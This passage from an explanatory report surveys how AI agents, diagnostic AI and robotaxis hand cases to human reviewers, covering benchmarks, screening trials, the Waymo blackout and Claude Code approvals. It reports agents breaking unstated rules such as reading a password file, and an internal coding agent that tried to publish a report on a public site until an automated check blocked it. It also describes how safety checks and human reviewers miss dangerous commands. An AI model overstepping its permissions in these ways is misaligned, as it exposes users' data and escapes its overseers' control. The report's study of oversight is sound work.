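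All these models are now several releases old. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 20,160 runs of 48 tasks. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task without breaking any of its rules.

| What the instructions left out | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions |
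|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A rule, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered questions during the runs, so for the last column the researchers replaced each run in which an agent had asked something with the same system's average result under full instructions. The estimate of 3.2% implies that agents asked in only about 4% of the runs with a missing rule. The 0% partly reflects the scoring, which marked agents down for breaking a rule they never saw. These violations still matter because people often forget to state such rules, and an agent that reads a file of passwords to finish its work gives its user no sign that anything went wrong, whereas a missing goal tends to leave the work visibly unfinished.

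How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Across all the incomplete instructions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in an average of 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A company may therefore be able to make its agent ask more often by changing the harness, without replacing or retraining the model.

### When an answer still helps

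An agent can also ask a question too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by supplying the missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table gives the share of short tool-use tasks in a benchmark that were solved in at least one of three attempts.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
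|---|---:|---:|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal late has already built the wrong thing. Information about inputs stays somewhat useful for longer, probably because the agent can find part of it by exploring. At 90%, it seems to have done more harm than good, although each figure is based on at most 28 combinations of task and model.

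In a separate trial with 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%, long after clarifying a missing goal had lost most of its value.

Agents discover many gaps only by working, so asking everything at the start would not solve this. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's database tools and left it only the task description, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent may do best to explore first, ask about the goal before it changes anything, and ask about inputs only after searching for them.

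### Predicting whether help would change the answer

Kiyani and colleagues tested their rule that a model should ask for help when it is likely to improve the output. They used three models on medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household robot plans and hard maths problems. No people took part, and help meant further test results, a database query, the locations of objects in the house, or a hint from a stronger solver.

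In the baseline, each model decided for itself when to get help. The researchers measured how often it went without help that would have improved its answer, then set their own method to miss such help equally often. At that rate, using a score learned from the text of each case led to fewer requests for help than the baseline in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using the model's confidence alone was unreliable, leading to fewer requests than the baseline in some combinations and many more in others.

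The method's random requests for help also give an estimate of how many cases it misses. Suppose it randomly asks about 50 of 1,000 cases that it would otherwise handle alone, and help improves three of the answers. Each checked case represents 20, so help would have improved about 60 of the 1,000 answers. This estimate does not depend on the confidence score, so it can reveal confident errors, provided the help is good enough to correct them.

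### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

A company also has to know whether its chosen threshold will work on new cases. READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues applied to clinical audits, tests this in two stages. The researchers used 375 cases to find the threshold that required the least review while meeting a target of 76% reliability plus a five-point margin. They then applied that threshold unchanged to another 375 cases. A system qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the margin and only 46% without it, so a threshold that just meets its target on past cases will often fail on new ones.

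GLM-5.2 would have needed the least review, 10.9% of cases, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%. But it failed because the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it pass, because they would have seen too few cases to add more than about one percentage point.

READY also gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify: 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers assumed 90% for all three, so GPT-5.6 Luna would no longer qualify if reviewers were more than one percentage point less accurate than assumed. The same assumption limits what any threshold can achieve. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician.

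A person who steps in during a task changes the rest of the run, so testing each policy requires new runs, not just saved answers.

### Four ways to route a case

These studies imply four kinds of policy, which differ in what they need to know.

| Policy | What it needs | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | A score that ranks cases well, and test cases to set the cut-off | The model, the cases or the costs change |
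| Threshold set by cost | The costs, and accurate probabilities near the threshold | The probabilities are inflated or invented |
| Trained policy | Many examples with known best choices | The work differs from the training, or information is missing |
| Stopping rule during the task | A signal that becomes informative early | The agent is confidently wrong, or help loses value while it waits |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to test, and READY shows how, but it can be too low when the agent moves to a task where errors cost more. Suppose a company sets the threshold at 75% for drafting invoices, where an error costs as much as four reviews, and then lets the same agent send payments, where an error costs as much as 20. The cost rule would raise the threshold to 95%. If the company leaves it at 75%, the agent will still act on payment decisions with an 80% chance of being right. Errors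 on those decisions will cost an average of four reviews per decision, while having a person check each one would cost one review.

A trained policy can adapt to new costs if it takes them as an input, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model did. Otherwise, training fixes the costs. Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps found. The per-question rewards alone make a question worthwhile whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. A company whose engineers could not tolerate three irrelevant questions for every useful one would have to change the rewards and retrain the model.

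A stopping rule can prevent the most wasted work, but Shaikh's version assumes that the helper is equally effective whenever it takes over. Gulati and colleagues found that this did not hold when the goal was missing, because waiting until the middle of the task lost most of the benefit of asking. A rule for such tasks would have to include that loss when weighing each further step, which would favour asking earlier.

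No study has run all four policies on the same tasks. Any of them could fail on an AM-Bench-style task that has a missing rule, if the agent finishes without trouble and stays confident. Kiyani and colleagues' random requests would bring a few such cases to a person, who would still have to notice that the agent had opened a file it shouldn't have.

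## Experiments in which people decide the cases handed to them

A person who receives a case from an agent or a diagnostic program still has to notice what is wrong. In Anthropic's August 2026 trial of permission requests from a coding agent, 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89%.

### One dangerous command in each session

The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The automated check is a classifier meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

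| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers blocked 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

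The testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat over a session. This looks like the cry-wolf effect, with harmless requests acting as false alarms, but tiredness could also cause the decline.

Anthropic tested its own product on people whose own code was not at risk, and it published the figures in the announcement that made the check the default. The announcement doesn't include how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The agent also asked about routine actions whether or not it was unsure, so the trial doesn't show how well people would review a few doubtful cases.

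A catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 62.5% needed to break even in the 1,000-decision example, but the 62.5% assumes that 40% of alarms are right and that preventing an error is worth four reviews. Suppose instead that one command in 50 is dangerous and that reading a request takes five seconds. At a 13.6% catch rate, people would spend about half an hour reading some 370 requests for every dangerous command they stopped. That is worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's database, though the automated check would have stopped many more dangerous commands.

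### Two readers for the riskiest mammograms

Medical researchers have tested selective handover more carefully, especially in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one radiologist.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports a trial in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to call back the riskiest 1% of women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without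 AI. A computer assigned the women to the groups at random, and the radiologists rolled a die before each session to choose which group's images to read.

The table covers about 40,000 women in the AI group at the interim analysis. It leaves out 306 examinations that the AI failed to score.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
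| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | about 14 |

MASAI routed examinations by risk score, not by the AI's confidence in its own answer. Ranking by confidence would give a similar order for most women, because cancer is so rare. Even at a score of 10, radiologists found cancer in only 7% of examinations, so the riskiest images were also the ones on which a verdict of "no cancer" was least certain. The two methods differ on the most obvious cancers, which a confidence rule would let the AI decide alone but MASAI sent to two people. A radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial cannot show what happens to cases that nobody reads.

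Despite their instructions, the radiologists called back only 189 women from the 490 examinations that the score placed in the top-risk group, and 136 of those women had cancer.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial was designed to do. Because the interval includes both a large reduction and a moderate increase, the results support the conclusion that screening with AI is not much worse on this measure, but they don't prove that it is better.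 Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless presents the same result, 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, as fewer missed cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The number of readings was 44% lower with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

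The higher sensitivity therefore comes mostly from 1.4 extra detected cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. At the interim stage, radiologists had found 60 in situ cancers (ones that have not spread into surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without.

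MASAI compared two complete procedures, so its results can't separate the effect of choosing cases for a second reader from the effects of the marks, the visible scores or the instruction to call women back. The trial is good evidence that radiologists can cut the number of readings by nearly half without a large rise in missed cancers, as long as a radiologist still looks at every image.

### Letting the AI decide when it is sure

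Decision referral uses the AI's confidence to choose which cases a person decides. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a version of it on German records in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. It classifies examinations that score below a lower threshold as normal and those that score above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the rest without seeing the AI's assessment. The table shows results from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

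| Who decides | Cancers found | Normal examinations cleared | Share correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, more cautious about clearing | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The AI did worse than radiologists overall but better on the cases where its confidence was high, so the main setting, which left the other cases to radiologists, outperformed both.

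But no radiologist in the study decided cases handed over by the AI. Leibig and colleagues combined the AI's scores with decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, while reading every mammogram without AI. The simulation assumes that radiologists would decide the difficult cases just as well if they saw only those. It also includes only cancers that screening had detected, so a tumour that both original readers missed could not be counted as an error by the AI or the radiologists. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

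*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a method that also uses information about the people who receive the cases. It works from past cases that record the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis, and it does not require retraining the original AI. CoDoC estimates who is more likely to be right at each score, and defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician is more likely to be right than the AI. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores because a small sample may contain only a few dozen cancers.

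On British mammograms, CoDoC handed some cases to the usual two readers, with a third opinion where needed. Together they found 68.3% of cancers and cleared 96.9% of healthy women, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for the usual procedure alone, while readings per examination fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The shares of cancers found are lower than in the German study partly because the British figures include every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. This study also reused old decisions.

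Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh to choose who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems but gave no significant benefit for the two most accurate, which may be the study's most useful result. The researchers then made the task artificially easy by allowing up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and training the method on the test cases, but this hardly helped. Both systems were much better than the radiologists, and their scores did not pick out cases in which the radiologists had an advantage. Any organisation with records of past decisions could run the same test before it hires reviewers.

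### What to tell the reviewer

Both simulations assume that people decide the cases handed to them as they would in ordinary work. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal. Their model decided 99% of the pictures and left people the 1% on which it was least reliable. They estimated that this would cut a month's human work from about 300 hours to at most three.

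The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed them 80 of the deferred pictures, chosen so that the model was right about exactly half. For each picture, participants saw the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, though they did not measure this.

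Showing the prediction lowered people's average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Seeing only the model's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model on the pictures it got right, so correct predictions could change fewer answers than wrong ones.

The deferred pictures were hard for people as well as for the model. Without the model's prediction, Bondi and colleagues' participants were right on 66.3% of the deferred pictures the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. Volunteers who had labelled the full collection were right about 96% of the time. They were different people, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that accuracy on ordinary cases can be a poor guide to accuracy on deferred ones.

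At these rates, reviewers in the 1,000-decision example would correct about 30 of the 60 flagged errors and wrongly change about 30 of the 90 flagged decisions that were correct, so the 150 reviews would not improve accuracy. The example is fairly close to the real task, since it assumes the system is right on 60% of flagged cases and the camera model was right on 58% of all the pictures it deferred.

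A deferral message can also do harm, as it did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The AI might show predictions for two of the conditions and "the model defers to you" beside the third. The table shows treatment decisions on the conditions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

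| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Needless treatments given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding a wrong prediction eliminated the needless treatments it had caused, but not the missed treatments. Clinicians gave a needed treatment 69% of the time without AI and 58% after a deferral. The 62.5% break-even rate happens to fall between these figures, but a hospital would have to calculate its own rate from its own costs.

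The deferral message may have helped with photographs but hurt with patients because Bondi and colleagues asked only one question per picture, which left nothing to compare the deferral with. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a clinician who reads that pneumonia is likely and that the model defers on heart failure may take the deferral as a weak "no", or may simply think more about pneumonia. They had required participants to confirm that a deferral expressed no opinion, but this was apparently not enough to prevent the problem.

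Experience with decision-support software may help clinicians handle deferrals. Among clinicians who had used such software before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points after a deferral, compared with 13 points among the rest. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. All participants saw their cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference between conditions.

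### Deciding together or dividing the cases

An organisation can have both the AI and a person look at the same case, or it can give each case to only one of them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of the two. The study of Vara's system covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in 12 German screening centres.

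The system tagged 57% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it suspicious with high confidence, a safety-net alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist therefore formed an opinion before seeing the AI's rating, which avoids some of the influence that Bondi and colleagues measured.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds on 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancers. If one in ten did, the radiologists caught about 64% of the cancers the alerts flagged.

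After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis to correct for this, so their evidence is weaker than that of a randomised trial such as MASAI.

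They then calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every examination it tagged as normal and no radiologist had read them.

| Compared with two readers and no AI | Cancers found | Women called back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologists read everything, with AI | +17.6% | −2.5% |
| AI clears the examinations it tags as normal | +16.7% | −15.0% |

Dividing the cases would have missed very few cancers and avoided many needless call-backs. In the AI group, radiologists called back 1,905 women whose examinations had a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 call-backs for each cancer, compared with about six for examinations without the tag. The 20 cancers were confident errors by the AI, found only because radiologists still read those images. If the cases had been divided, these 20 women would have received a normal result.

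The normal tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. In the control group, where they did not see the tag, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, so the control group's rate was nearly twice as high. But the cancer counts are small, the groups were self-selected, and radiologists called back no fewer of these women when they could see the tag.

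*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another comparison, the ScreenTrustCAD trial. AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, though that difference could be due to chance. In screening, having a person review the cases on which the AI is confident finds slightly more cancers but adds much more work and many more false alarms. This supports dividing the cases between AI and people, but only where someone has measured the AI's confident errors as thoroughly as these studies did. There is seldom a two-year follow-up of everything a coding agent or a lender's software approved.

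### Why reviewers do well in some studies and badly in others

Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, while the radiologists in MASAI maintained screening quality with far fewer readings. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to one cause. Only the decline over a session comes from a comparison within one study, but testers were not randomly assigned to long and short sessions.

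One likely cause is the share of real problems among the cases people see. Each tester met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, whereas one in 14 of the mammograms that went to two readers contained a detected cancer. The laboratory experiments suggest that people respond more readily when alarms are often right. But a low share need not make people careless. Even among the MASAI examinations with a risk score of 10, about 13 in 14 led to no cancer diagnosis. The radiologists knew their job was to find the few cancers, while the testers thought they were there to code.

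Time probably matters too. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those for which the AI had a safety-net warning ready. With fewer cases, they could spend longer on the difficult ones. By contrast, a person who wants a coding agent to get on with its work has a reason to click quickly.

Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and most read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Bondi and colleagues gave their participants a short training session. But expertise did not protect people from the effects of a deferral in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where missed treatments rose by about the same amount among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training.

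Finally, a reviewer may have information that the system lacks. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 women whom radiologists called back despite a score of 9 or less had reported a symptom, such as a lump. The AI had only the images. At an American centre in Dvijotham and colleagues' study, radiologists also had three-dimensional scans that the AI lacked. Alone, the radiologists found 50.0% of cancers and the AI found 48.3%, but with CoDoC choosing between them the figure was 56.9%. The camera-trap participants had only the same pictures as the model, and they did no better than chance on the ones it got wrong.

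Information that the AI lacks helps only if people use it well. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could read each patient's history, medication and examination findings, while the AI used the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details. Even so, the clinicians made the right decision on the difficult conditions only 62% of the time without AI, and did no better when the AI handed them the case.

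## Records of handovers in deployed robotaxis and software agents

Unlike researchers in an experiment, companies that run robotaxis and software agents can't control when requests for help arrive. They also often never learn whether unreviewed decisions were right. But their records cover far more decisions than any trial, and the mistakes have real consequences.

### The San Francisco power cut

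On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. Its cars drive themselves but can send questions to remote assistants. According to Waymo, the assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and a car can use or reject their advice.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a car's software is uncertain, it may request confirmation from a human assistant that the car can go, and the car waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state.

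| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | The first signals went dark, and cars crossed them without notable trouble |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling cars because some of its own facilities had lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number, and answers slowed |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended rides and hurried to park its cars or call them back |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, which averaged almost two per car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding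 to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The head of the city's emergency department said problems with the cars began almost as soon as the city lost power, whereas Waymo said the afternoon went smoothly. Both could be right if the first few signals lost power before most of the city did.

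### One cause, hundreds of requests

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One assistant for every 43 cars can be plenty if the cars request help at unrelated times. If each car requests help once an hour and each answer takes about a minute, the assistants would receive an average of 50 requests a minute and could answer 70. By a standard queueing formula, about one request in 200 would have to wait.

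Now suppose that 400 of the cars are in a blackout. Each reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in four of them. This adds 50 requests a minute, bringing the total to 100, but the assistants can still answer only 70. Although waiting cars send no new requests, about 140 cars are waiting after about six minutes, and a new request then takes about two minutes to reach an assistant. These figures are only an illustration, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long answers normally take.

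The queue grows because the cars run similar software and face the same unusual signals, so when one car is uncertain about a decision, others nearby probably are too. A bigger fleet makes everyday demand for confirmations steadier but makes a surge like this larger. Waymo set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller outages.

Delays can also cause further delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a human assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to go while another car still blocks it. Smith suspects that the robotaxi industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

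In Saketos and colleagues' model of a review queue, the system decides more cases itself as the queue gets longer. Waymo's cars, by contrast, kept waiting for an answer, even though a car does more harm the longer it stands in a junction.

### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out for all cars there. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo product manager as saying that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Staff can make one judgment about the blackout instead of hundreds about separate junctions, as when a plant groups alarms that have one cause.

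But the change also removes a human check from crossings the cars were unsure about. How much this matters depends on how often assistants told a car not to go, which Waymo has not published. The checks caused long delays for little benefit if assistants almost always confirmed that it was safe. But if they sometimes held back a car because a police officer was directing traffic, the cars will now have to recognise the officer without help.

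In Fortune, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble, which by Waymo's timeline was about an hour before it did. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Concern for passengers is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but not to accept new ones.

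Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for large failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings and Koopman both want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense because when a single event causes a surge in requests for remote help, the surge grows with the number of cars in the area. But keeping enough staff for the worst surge would be expensive, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

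Extra staff also can't help cars that have lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but an earthquake could prevent requests from getting through at all. The car's behavior while it waits therefore matters. Smith argues that a car that simply stops in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve the industry's "level 4" label, meant for cars that need no person to take over.

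### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

A fast answer is useful only if it is right. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a school bus that stopped in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law required oncoming vehicles to stop, and an empty Waymo car was the first to do so.

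The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

In this case, asking for help turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, which critics see as a risk, but this assistant was in the United States. Waymo's typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds also seems too short to explain the mistake.

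*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven self-driving vehicle companies it covered claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case casts doubt on this claim. A car that asks for help because it can't resolve a situation has little basis for rejecting the answer. It could still weigh the possible consequences, since waiting unnecessarily for a bus takes seconds, while passing one wrongly could kill a child. For example, Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus.

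Outsiders cannot work out how often assistants are wrong, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff help the vehicles. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's schools recorded six, but these totals do not separate cars that acted alone from those that followed an assistant's answer.

Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to prevent school bus safety violations. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although citations only cover violations that somebody recorded.

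### When a coding agent asks

Software agents also stop to ask people questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. In a separate article, Anthropic reports that users interrupted complex tasks only slightly more often than simple ones.

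The agent asks more often on hard tasks, which suggests that it can partly recognize when it needs help. But Anthropic acknowledges that it may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask important ones.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
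| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent can stop for a missing password without recognising its own uncertainty, because it can't continue without the password. The 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections are the best evidence of questions the agent should have asked, but they include only problems that users noticed. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the sessions to check because of privacy rules.

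Experienced users approved fewer actions but stepped in more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

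A user who watches an agent has to notice problems without being asked, perhaps after the agent has already acted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and staying attentive for that long would be much harder.

### Approving plans and approving commands

Claude Code can ask for approval of a single command or of a whole plan before it starts work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take another action but rejected 39% of plans.

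If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so that approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of carelessness, because most of them approved a plainly dangerous command. The 97% also covers only the requests that people saw, and many users had arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

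Plans get more scrutiny for several likely reasons. A plan arrives before the work starts, so it is easy to change. It is usually in ordinary language, and the user may know better than the agent whether it will achieve what they want. A command tends to arrive in the middle of the work, and judging it may require technical knowledge. Anthropic says people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests and tend to care most about the overall strategy.

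The two rejection rates also measure different things. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% is not a count of errors caught. Some people who ask for a plan have already decided to review it carefully.

Individual actions need checking even when the plan is good, because the agent may improvise when something goes wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A user who had approved a plan to upload the report internally would have had no warning. Claude Code's automated check blocked the action and asked the user what to do.

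In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It lets an action go ahead if it looks safe and otherwise blocks it, and the agent then looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In October, Anthropic announced a similar default for most of its Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

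Under this policy, users see far fewer requests, and a larger share of them should involve a real problem. The laboratory experiments suggest that people would take such requests more seriously. However, Anthropic has not published how well users judge them, and if the check wrongly allows an action, no one is asked about it.

### People behind personal agents

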